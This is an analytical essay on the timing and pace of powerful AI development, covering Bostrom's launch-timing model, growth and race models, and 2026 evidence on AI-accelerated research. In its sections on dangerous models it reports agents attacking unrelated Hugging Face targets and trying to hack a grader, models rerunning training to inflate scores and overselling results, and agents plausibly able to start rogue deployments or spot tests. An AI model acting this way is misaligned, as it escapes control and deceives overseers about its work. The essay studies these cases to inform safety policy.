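Bostrom's most practical suggestion is to replace the fixed launch date with a rule based on safety test results. He models a series of tests that dangerous systems usually fail and safer ones usually pass. In one scenario, testing cuts the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, because good results let developers launch sooner. In another, it doubles the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 but lowers the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. Testing doesn't help if the people in charge would launch even after a failed test.

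No one can directly set the date when powerful AI is launched. Bostrom lists many ways a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Development could move to less careful companies or into secret military programmes, an overhang of unused computing power could build up, or a short moratorium could become a permanent ban. He therefore says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

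### A simplified example

A simplified version of the calculation, with illustrative numbers that are not Bostrom's, shows more clearly what determines the answer. In it, people die at a rate m each year while they wait. The risk of catastrophe at launch starts at 20% and falls over time as p(t) = 0.2·e^(−kt), where k is the speed of safety progress. Life after a successful launch is so much longer or better that the years before it barely count.

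A person then wants the best possible chance of reaching that life. This is e^(−mt)·(1 − p(t)), the chance of surviving the wait multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well. Waiting a little longer raises the chance of a good launch at a proportional rate of k·p/(1 − p) a year, and lowers the chance of surviving until then at a rate of m. The best launch date comes when the two are equal:

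k·p/(1 − p) = m

If k·p/(1 − p) is below m at the start, people should launch immediately. The table shows results for m = 0.01, slightly more than the share of people who die each year now, and for m = 0.0001, which reflects a concern for future generations, as explained below.

| Speed of safety progress | Best wait if m = 0.01 | Risk at launch | Best wait if m = 0.0001 | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
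| k = 0.5 (risk falls 39% a year) | 4.6 years | 2% | 14 years | 0.02% |
| k = 0.05 (risk falls 5% a year) | 3.6 years | 17% | 92 years | 0.2% |
| k = 0.02 (risk falls 2% a year) | Launch now | 20% | 185 years | 0.5% |

With k = 0.5, waiting 4.6 years raises a person's chance of reaching the better life from 80% to about 94%. With k = 0.05, waiting 3.6 years raises it only from 80% to 80.3%, because deaths during the wait cancel nearly all the benefit of the safer launch. In that case, someone who cares only about people alive now has almost no reason to argue about the date. The longest wait in this example is about eight years, when k is around 0.12.

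The smaller value of m stands for someone who counts all future generations. So many people might live later that those who die during a delay are a tiny part of the total, and the main drawback of waiting is the chance that humanity loses its future in some other way, such as a nuclear war. If that chance is one in 10,000 each year and k is 0.05, the best wait is 92 years, and almost everyone now alive would die before the launch. If it is one in 1,000, the best wait falls to 46 years. So two people who both care about the distant future could still disagree about pace because one thinks such a catastrophe is more likely.

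The example assumes a single launch, a single decision-maker and no rivals who might launch first. It also assumes that every failure kills everyone, although a failure might kill only some people or leave survivors with lives worse than death. In the example, people learn nothing from tests, the death rate never changes, and safety progress continues at the same speed throughout the wait. Most importantly, nobody knows k or the starting risk.

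### Whose lives count

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion about delay in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". There he took the impersonal view and argued that even a very long delay to new technology could be worthwhile if it made human extinction less likely. If civilisation could last a hundred million years, a century of delay would waste a millionth of that time, but cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it on average. The two papers do not contradict each other, because Bostrom counts different people in each.

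The impersonal view can also favour going faster. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. If so, faster growth could raise the chance of long-run survival by shortening the dangerous period, even if it added to the risk at first.

Most people probably hold neither view in its pure form. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, one reader calculated the best wait for people who care a little about future generations, enough to give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 11 years instead of eight months. People would expect to live another 1,008 years instead of 1,120, and the risk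 at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%. A modest concern for future generations is therefore enough to overturn Bostrom's short waits, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use them as a guide.

Even for people who consider only their own interests, the best launch date depends on age and health. In the simplified example with k = 0.5, a patient whose yearly death rate is 10% should want to wait about four months, while a healthy 20-year-old, whose rate is about 0.07%, should want to wait about ten years. They could agree on every fact about AI and still want launch dates almost a decade apart. Anyone setting policy for all of society has to weigh these interests against each other, and averaging them is only one way to do it.

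People also differ in how much they mind irreversible losses. A society that waits too long to launch powerful AI can still do so later, but it can't try again if it launches too early and dies out. This is a reason for caution, though a weaker one than it first appears, because the deaths of patients during the delay are also irreversible.

### Growth and extinction

Some economists have weighed the risk of extinction against gains in income. On that measure, the benefits look smaller, and so does the risk worth taking. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a small chance of ending humanity in each year of use, and that people choose how many years to use it.

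The answer depends on how much people would pay to stay alive. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and need extra money less. People should keep using the AI until the ratio equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk of dying from it. If growth is 10% and the yearly risk is 1%, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times what a person consumes in a year.

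How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra money loses its value so fast that no income could lift wellbeing above a certain ceiling, they should accept much less risk. In Jones's main example of this kind, they stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. They would not accept much more risk even for infinite wealth, because it would bring them only slightly closer to the ceiling.

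The results are also extremely sensitive to the yearly risk. If it is 2% instead of 1%, people should stop immediately in both cases. Jones chose these figures as illustrations, and no one can measure the real risk precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%. His model is therefore more useful for identifying what the decision depends on than for making the decision.

Jones finds an exception to this caution when AI also helps people live longer. They may then rationally accept a large risk of extinction, because they are risking years of life to gain more of them, and extra years lose value more slowly than extra money does. This explains why Bostrom's cut-offs are so high. It also means that people disagree about pace partly because they disagree about what AI will do for medicine. Someone who expects AI to cure ageing has a reason to take risks that would be foolish for someone who expects it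 mainly to make people richer.

In Jones's simple model, stopping the AI does not make it any safer to use later. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends the model to allow for safety progress during a pause. An error in Houlden's code hid some of the cases in which pausing is best until a correction in August 2025.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how an existing technology spreads through the economy. In their model, each sector can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be very harmful. If it does, some sectors that adopted it will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, so society does best to adopt it slowly at first and speed up later.

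Their most surprising result is that a faster-growing technology should sometimes be adopted more slowly, if the damage from a disaster would be large compared with the benefits. A more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong. Its benefits also come later, when it will have grown enormously, so a short delay at the start sacrifices relatively little.

This is a better argument for pacing than most that AI companies make, but it relies on two assumptions that favour patience. The first is that people learn about the danger at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. If they learn mainly by using it, slow adoption also slows the learning. The second is that the household in the model lives forever, so the model leaves out the deaths of people waiting for a cure, which is the harm from delay that Bostrom cares about most.

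Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, both economists at MIT, also explain why companies may move too fast even when they understand the danger. A company gets the profits from adopting a technology early but bears only part of the harm. Social media platforms, for example, could profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the technology according to the harm it could do in each sector or, where that is impractical, keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until people know more.

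### Objections to Bostrom

Many of Bostrom's critics object to his premise more than to his arithmetic. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the choice to count only existing people a "deniability clause". Bostrom can say that his conclusions follow from an assumption he doesn't endorse, but a policymaker may remember only the advice to hurry. Häggström also doubts that ordinary people want what the model maximises. He expects most would refuse even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, and Bostrom has none showing that they would accept. Häggström adds that Bostrom never mentions asking for their consent.

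In the forum discussion, Bostrom replied that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance" and does not hold it all things considered. He thinks the interests of existing people may be one part of a more complicated moral view, and that it helps to work out what each part implies before combining them. This is a normal way to do philosophy, but Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, pointed out that Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" in his conclusion without adding that this holds only if future people do not count.

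Habryka thinks the person-affecting premise is so bad that its implications are hardly worth exploring. He argues that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have gambled everything on very small chances of immortality, and humanity might well have died out. Bostrom answers that governments usually take an even narrower view, since they care little about foreigners, let alone people in future millennia. Habryka replies that governments plan for nuclear waste and climate change, and that caring less about future people is very different from indifference to extinction.

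Habryka has the stronger argument. Bostrom is right that governments spend far more on the living, but his results can change even if governments value future people less than the living. In the test above, 10% of a person's life expectancy was enough. One defender of the premise argued in the forum thread on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that if 10²³ possible future people all count, the billions now alive become a rounding error, and that no decent morality treats them that way. This is a good reason to limit the impersonal view, but it does not show that future people count for nothing.

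Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that Bostrom leaves out much of what living people want, including happy lives for their children, the survival of the world, and perhaps a world they can understand. Bostrom agreed that concern for children favours a later launch, but said that concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He did not address the wish for the world to survive, which he left for a separate analysis. That is a large omission even on his own terms, since existing people have that wish.

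Bostrom notes that the chance of catastrophe in his model could also stand for the expected share of people who die. Another reader pointed out that the 97% cut-off would then apply equally to a plan that killed 97% of humanity for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that plan monstrous, yet it is arguably better than a 97% chance that everyone dies, because the survivors could have children and civilisation could continue. Bostrom replied that the cut-off shows only when life expectancy goes up, not what is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the plan would produce extreme inequality between those who died and those who lived. These replies are fair, but in making them Bostrom concedes that expected years of life cannot settle the question alone.

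The last objection works even if only existing people matter. Several readers complained that Bostrom treats superintelligence as the only likely route to much longer lives. He does calculate that it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that medicine alone would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, because most people now alive could then expect to live until it arrived. But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could change his answer more than many of the quantities he models in detail.

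Bostrom replied that longevity medicine has progressed slowly so far, but that improving it would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile. He thinks AI short of superintelligence might help, and counts this as another reason to pause late. Developers could use the models they already have to look for treatments, and each treatment that worked would make waiting for a safer launch less harmful.

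## Which unknown facts decide whether slowing down helps?

Bostrom's calculations depend on the chance that powerful AI causes a catastrophe and on how quickly safety work lowers that chance. Nobody knows either number, and people who disagree about pace are partly guessing at them. Evidence from 2026 should narrow the guesses. It covers whether AI is speeding up its own development, how dangerously current models behave, how much extra time would improve safety, and whether a slowdown would end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

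### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Amodei's first reason for slowing down was that AI systems were helping to build their successors, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. If he is right, capabilities will grow more in the next year than in the last, while governments and safety researchers may work no faster.

His own company, Anthropic, reports that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company admits that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent guessed that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's best model, as they would have without AI. Such guesses are unreliable. METR (2026) criticised the sample size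 and framing of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, and cited its own research on how badly people answer such questions.

Anthropic's tests of the models are more informative. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would do next. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. These results show that models are improving, but not that they have better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong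 and used another copy of Claude as the judge.

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR placed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result, which is that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the nineteen months before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

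That estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Other analyses of the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check the strongest part of the case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at publicly released models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The timing only partly fits Amodei's account, because the acceleration began in late 2025, when METR thinks causes other than AI contributed to it.

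Anthropic's safety policy sets a factor of two as the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. In the public version of an August document, the company said AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. By November the company was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence, says she thinks Anthropic has already met it.

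METR's estimate had a large effect on the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses it to calculate that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November. The forecasters now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Extending the recent trend in the quality of AI's research decisions puts its arrival in summer 2027, and extending the trend in staff-reported productivity gains puts it in mid-2028.

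These forecasts rest mostly on METR's estimate, so they add little independent support for it. The group has also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

Evidence about other companies is thinner. Amodei writes that recursive self-improvement is starting across the industry, and Mowshowitz considers METR's estimate consistent with what OpenAI has been saying about itself. But this evidence is mostly developers' descriptions of their own work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two possible explanations for why the figure is lower, at 1.4, when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its acceleration look larger than it was, or its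 models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Neither explanation shows how much the other companies have sped up.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could carry out a whole research project. It gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a better way of improving a model after its initial training. Epoch compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training, and Sol seems to have produced it by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not work at all. Newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper did better but still fell short of the human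 method's gain, so carrying out a good idea was hard for them too.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' authors graded the work and rejected both results.

These findings are compatible with METR's. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from small steps, in which someone scales a system up, sees what breaks, fixes it and tries again. AI can make that work much faster without being able to invent a new method, but the work it can't do limits the overall speedup. If AI does 80% of AI research ten times as fast as people did, and people do the other 20% at their old speed, research as a whole goes about 3.6 times as fast. However fast AI does its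 share, the total can't exceed five times the old speed until AI takes over some of the remaining 20%. The supply of chips for experiments also limits the speedup. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, expect limits of this kind to slow progress eventually, but say that nobody knows when.

There is fairly good evidence that one company is moving about twice as fast as before, and weaker evidence that others are. There is no direct evidence yet that the acceleration will feed on itself until AI progress explodes. Even a pace that stays at twice the old one is a reason to slow down if safety work has not sped up too, because each new generation of models then arrives after half as much safety work.

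### How dangerous are current models?

In August 2026, METR published its investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The targets had nothing to do with the task the agents were working on. Citing METR's account, Amodei describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that sacrificed its own members for the success of the group. Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, writes that similar though less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at his own company.

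The incident shows that capable agents will sometimes break rules on a large scale without being told to. It also shows that many agents can do this together, which a developer who tests one agent at a time might miss. Their attempt to hack the grader suggests that they were trying to get a good score, and the incident does not show that they wanted power or meant to harm people. Pursuing a score is less sinister, but a much more capable system that will do anything for a good score could also be dangerous, because its supervisors are the people who can lower that score.

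Epoch's researchers saw a mild version of the same behaviour. Both models in their October test repeated nearly identical training runs until a useless method looked better by chance. Both recognised in their transcripts that this would falsely inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion. One model came from OpenAI and the other from Anthropic, which supports Amodei's view that the problem is not confined to one company.

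METR has also looked for such tendencies in the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that in early 2026, agents working inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without people knowing. The finding about motives is worrying, but a rogue deployment falls far short of a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low.

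Amodei fears that more capable agents of this kind could do catastrophic damage, assuming that alignment stays as it is. Alignment might improve, because developers now know what misbehavior to look for and can train against it. It might also get worse if developers rely more on training that rewards high scores.

Tests may not reveal which is happening. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A developer that sees less misbehaviour in its tests may therefore have a better-behaved model, or one that has learned to recognise when it is being tested.

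If the attack was mainly a failure of containment, OpenAI can build better test environments and everyone else can carry on, which is roughly what Huang recommends. If it came from training methods that all developers share, better containment would help for a while, but the industry would also need new training methods, which take time to find. The milder incidents at other companies make the second explanation more likely. But they provide little evidence about how large the risk is, and they cannot confirm Amodei's forecast of a catastrophic botnet within six to twelve months, because that forecast depends mostly on how fast capabilities grow.

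### Does extra time buy safety?

Extra time helps only if researchers know how to use it. Amodei thinks they now do, because current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes that a year or two of extra work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people much, so he thinks researchers could have learned little from them during a pause.

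He is probably right about the experiments, but a pause in 2023 could have been useful in other ways. The shared safety rules and outside audits that its supporters wanted did not require more capable models. If developers had let in embedded evaluators in 2023, those evaluators would have had three years of practice before the attack on Hugging Face.

The AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown of a year or two is far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes that "many years of slowdown are required" to make the risk very small. He does not believe developers are close to knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, even if AI helps with the research. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement, because the American lead over China is much shorter than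 the slowdown he thinks is necessary.

Some of this disagreement is about how safe AI needs to be. Greatly reducing a risk is a lower standard than making it very small, and should take less time. But Amodei also wrote in his second essay that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. So the two men also disagree about how difficult alignment is.

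No developer can train a model on every situation it will meet, so good behaviour learned in one setting has to carry over to others. The failures of 2026 suggest that it does not yet do so reliably. OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, and both models in Epoch's test inflated their results although they recognised what they were doing.

Such failures support Amodei in one respect, because researchers can now study problems that they could not study in the models of 2023. But if developers cannot yet prevent these failures in models that people can still test, Lifland has good reason to doubt that one or two more years would be enough to prepare for superintelligence.

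A slowdown could produce more safety research if AI did much of the work. In April 2026 Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem that resembles the one people would face with superintelligence. The agents were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

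Alignment research rarely comes with such a clear score, so someone usually has to check what the agents report. In Epoch's test, the write-ups oversold methods that did little. A false claim about a safety method could lead a company to release a dangerous model, not just waste money as a false claim about a training method would. Some safety work, such as watching how a model behaves once millions of people use it, also takes months however many agents are available.

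The evidence suggests that more time can make AI safer, though nobody can say how much safer per year. That is a reason for a slowdown of the length Amodei wants, provided that developers use the time for safety work. The evidence isn't enough to show that the risk would be very small by the end of that slowdown. Anyone who requires that should expect to wait longer, and should want the slowdown to end when the evidence is good enough rather than on a fixed date.

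### Would a slowdown store up a jump?

An overhang builds up when developers stop training more capable models but chips keep getting cheaper, companies keep buying more of them, and researchers keep finding algorithms that need less computing power for the same result. When the slowdown ends, a developer can use all of these gains in a single training run, and the next model may be far more capable than the last.

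Genewein and colleagues give growth rates that show how large the jump could be. Over the past decade, computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, and spending on it by about 2.5. Better algorithms have had the same effect as also tripling computing power each year. "Effective compute", the product of all three, has therefore grown about elevenfold a year. The table applies these rates to a two-year halt in frontier training.

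| What keeps improving during the halt | Growth in effective compute after two years |
|---|---|
| Chips only | 2 times |
| Chips and spending | 14 times |
| Chips and algorithms | 20 times |
| Chips, spending and algorithms | 127 times |

Pacing would leave less growth in effective compute unused than a pause would. If developers kept training new models but took two years to increase effective compute as much as they normally would in one, the unused growth after two years would be about 11-fold, instead of 127-fold after a pause.

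Even the largest jump would not make AI more capable than it would have been without the halt, because developers would have been using the same ingredients all along. The jump is harmful because it skips the intermediate models that developers would have released during those two years. Some of these would have failed in small ways that people could learn from, as OpenAI's agents did. After a halt, the first model to fail might be one that can do far more damage.

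The bottom row of the table is also a worst case. Companies spend more on chips each year because they expect to train and sell better models. If they believed a limit would last, they would order fewer. A short pause with a known end date is therefore most likely to create an overhang, because companies would keep buying chips to be ready when it ends. Restricting the computing power used for AI research would also slow progress in algorithms, since researchers find most improvements by running experiments.

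Anthropic's six-week delay had no such rule. The company postponed pretraining but continued its research. Lifland's median estimate is that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. His group expects a larger effect from restricting the computing power available for AI research, or from making developers wait before they use a new model to build the next one.

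How a slowdown ends matters as much as how long it lasts. Developers could lift a limit in stages, giving each new model only modestly more effective compute than the last and testing it before going further. This would restore the missing steps, but it would also require companies to hold back when they had the most to gain from breaking the agreement.

A long slowdown has another drawback, which staged limits would not remove. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a given AI workload falls by at least 75% each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. If the leading companies stopped advancing for that long, many others could afford to do what only the leaders can do now, including some who had never agreed to any limit. This objection is stronger against the many years of slowdown that Lifland wants than against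 the one or two that Amodei wants. Overhang is a reason to choose pacing over a short, complete pause, and to plan in advance how to lift the limits. It is a weak argument for continuing at full speed, because that would bring the same capabilities sooner and leave less time to prepare for them.

### Evidence that should change people's minds

People who see no need for a common slowdown, such as Huang and Zuckerberg, should worry more if outside evaluators find a similar acceleration at a second company. So far METR has measured it this closely only at Anthropic. These people should also worry more if a model invents a training method as good as the one in Epoch's test and reports its results honestly, because it would then be doing work that is now a bottleneck in AI research. Another attack like the one on Hugging Face would be stronger evidence against their view if it happened at a company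 that had already tightened its safeguards, since it would suggest that better engineering at each company is not enough.

Amodei should become less worried if capabilities return to their old rate of growth while AI does more and more of the research. That would mean human judgement or the supply of chips was limiting the feedback he fears. Epoch AI has listed over sixty tasks involved in AI research and rated how far AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. Repeating the ratings could show whether AI is starting to automate the hardest tasks or only the easy ones. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter most for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

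The dispute between Amodei and Lifland depends on whether alignment methods keep working as models improve. If a method developed on one generation of models also works on the next, and the results hold up in audits that the developers did not train for, Lifland should accept a shorter slowdown. If researchers have to start again with each generation, Amodei should ask for more than a year or two. Anthropic could use its delay as a small test by publishing what it changed in its next model's alignment and letting its embedded evaluators judge whether the change made a difference.

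Chip orders will provide evidence about overhang. If companies kept ordering as many chips as before after a credible limit on training was announced, there would be a real danger of a sudden jump in capabilities when the limit ended, and any agreement would have to cover chips or the way the limit ends. If orders fell, the overhang objection would be much weaker.

The forecasts for AI research will be the easiest to check. If nobody slows down and there is still no superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, the AI Futures Project will have been wrong about the most urgent part of its case. If there is one by then, people who waited for conclusive evidence that AI research was speeding up will have waited until it no longer needed human researchers.

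## Can one company slow down alone?

Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can put off training a model without waiting for its rivals. It would lose more from a longer slowdown, and the employees who signed the July statement thought "intense competitive pressure" kept any single company from trying one. Whether they are right depends on how much a company loses by slowing down alone and how much safer that makes everyone else. Models of the AI race provide rough estimates of both.

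### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The AI works with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

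A team gets 1 point if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e points, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more skill matters. When µ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping precautions.

Suppose two teams are racing, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is. If both take every precaution, each wins half the time and averages 0.5 points. A team that lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.9 wins about 60% of the time and averages 0.54 points, even though a tenth of its wins end in disaster. Its rival then has a reason to cut safety too. Both stop cutting at 0.5, where a team would lose as many points from added disasters as it would gain from winning more often. Each still wins half the time,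 but the chance of disaster is 50% and each averages 0.25 points.

The same comparison gives the rule for n teams. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s·e points. But the team also loses ε points in the 1/n of races it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is above 1, teams choose full safety. The table shows the chance of disaster when µ = 1.

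| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More enmity makes a disaster more likely in every row. Having more teams does too, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, more teams make a disaster less likely, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

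Surprisingly, a race can become more dangerous when teams know how close their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. People seem to behave similarly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a two-player race in which unsafe moves brought faster progress but a higher chance of a setback for the winner. Falling behind made players more likely to choose the unsafe moves. This is a warning for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have begun to exchange data on their progress without agreeing on a limit. If they agreed on one, the same data would help them check that both were keeping to it.

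We can use Armstrong and his co-authors' assumptions to calculate what happens if one team binds itself to full safety whatever the others do, a case they do not examine. If there are two teams, neither knows its own or the other's capability, and µ and e are again 1, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%. The rival can stay ahead without cutting safety much, so it settles at a safety level of about 0.82. The careful team wins only a third of the races, but it averages 0.33 points instead of 0.25 because none of its wins ends in disaster. With three teams, the risk falls from 67% to 50%, and the careful team wins 4% of the time. With five, it falls only from 80% to 75%, and the careful team almost never wins. A binding promise to be careful can therefore be worthwhile when a company has one serious rival, but it achieves little when there are four.

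Several of the model's assumptions do not fit today's companies. The race has no single finishing line. The leading American developers release models within months of one another, and the one in second place still has customers. Some safety work also improves the product, because customers want a model that follows instructions. A company therefore loses less by being cautious than it would in the model. But a company can cause a disaster without winning, as OpenAI's agents showed when they attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

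The teams also choose only once, while real companies choose again with every model. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) reviews the theory of repeated games, in which rivals can keep cooperating if they care enough about the future and can detect and punish cheating. Companies might therefore restrain themselves without a law. This is less likely if one of them expects its next model to win the race for good, because its rivals would have no later round in which to punish it.

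### What one company's restraint achieves

A newer model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), drops two of these assumptions. In it, any developer can cause the catastrophe, and arriving first improves a developer's odds of leading the market but doesn't guarantee it. Three developers each decide how much of their computing power to use for capability research. Slower capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up.

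Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, which for small amounts is nearly the same as the probability of catastrophe. If the three developers decided together, a reduction of 0.25% would make up for getting their profits a month later. A developer deciding alone needs 8.3%, which is 33 times as much. It counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, which raises the required reduction from 0.25% to 0.75%. It needs the other 7.5% because each month of delay gives its rivals a better chance of leading the market.

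In Gan's main scenario, three developers race from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses the best human experts in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule that suited all three would stretch the race to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. If one developer adopted that pace alone, the others would slow down a little, reducing the share of their computing power they use for research from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. That reduction in risk is 27% of the reduction under the common rule.

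Gan's formulas also imply that the careful developer would finish about four years after its rivals, and that its chance of leading the market would drop from 33% to about 1%. If it cut its research to 10% of its computing power, it would finish ten months behind with a 20% chance of leading, and the risk would be 68%. A six-week delay would lower its chance of leading by only about two percentage points.

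These numbers are illustrative. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He sets the advantage of arriving first to whatever level makes developers spend half their computing power on research, so the model cannot prove that competition drives them. When he lowers the risk at full speed to 25%, a developer deciding alone needs a reduction of 1.7%, about seven times what the group would need.

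Still, neither model supports the common claim that slowing down alone is pointless. Anyone who believed Gan's scenario should think a fall from 75% to 57% well worth having. But the careful company makes nearly the whole sacrifice for a benefit that everyone shares, and a company that thinks it would almost certainly lose will probably not volunteer.

### Can good practice spread?

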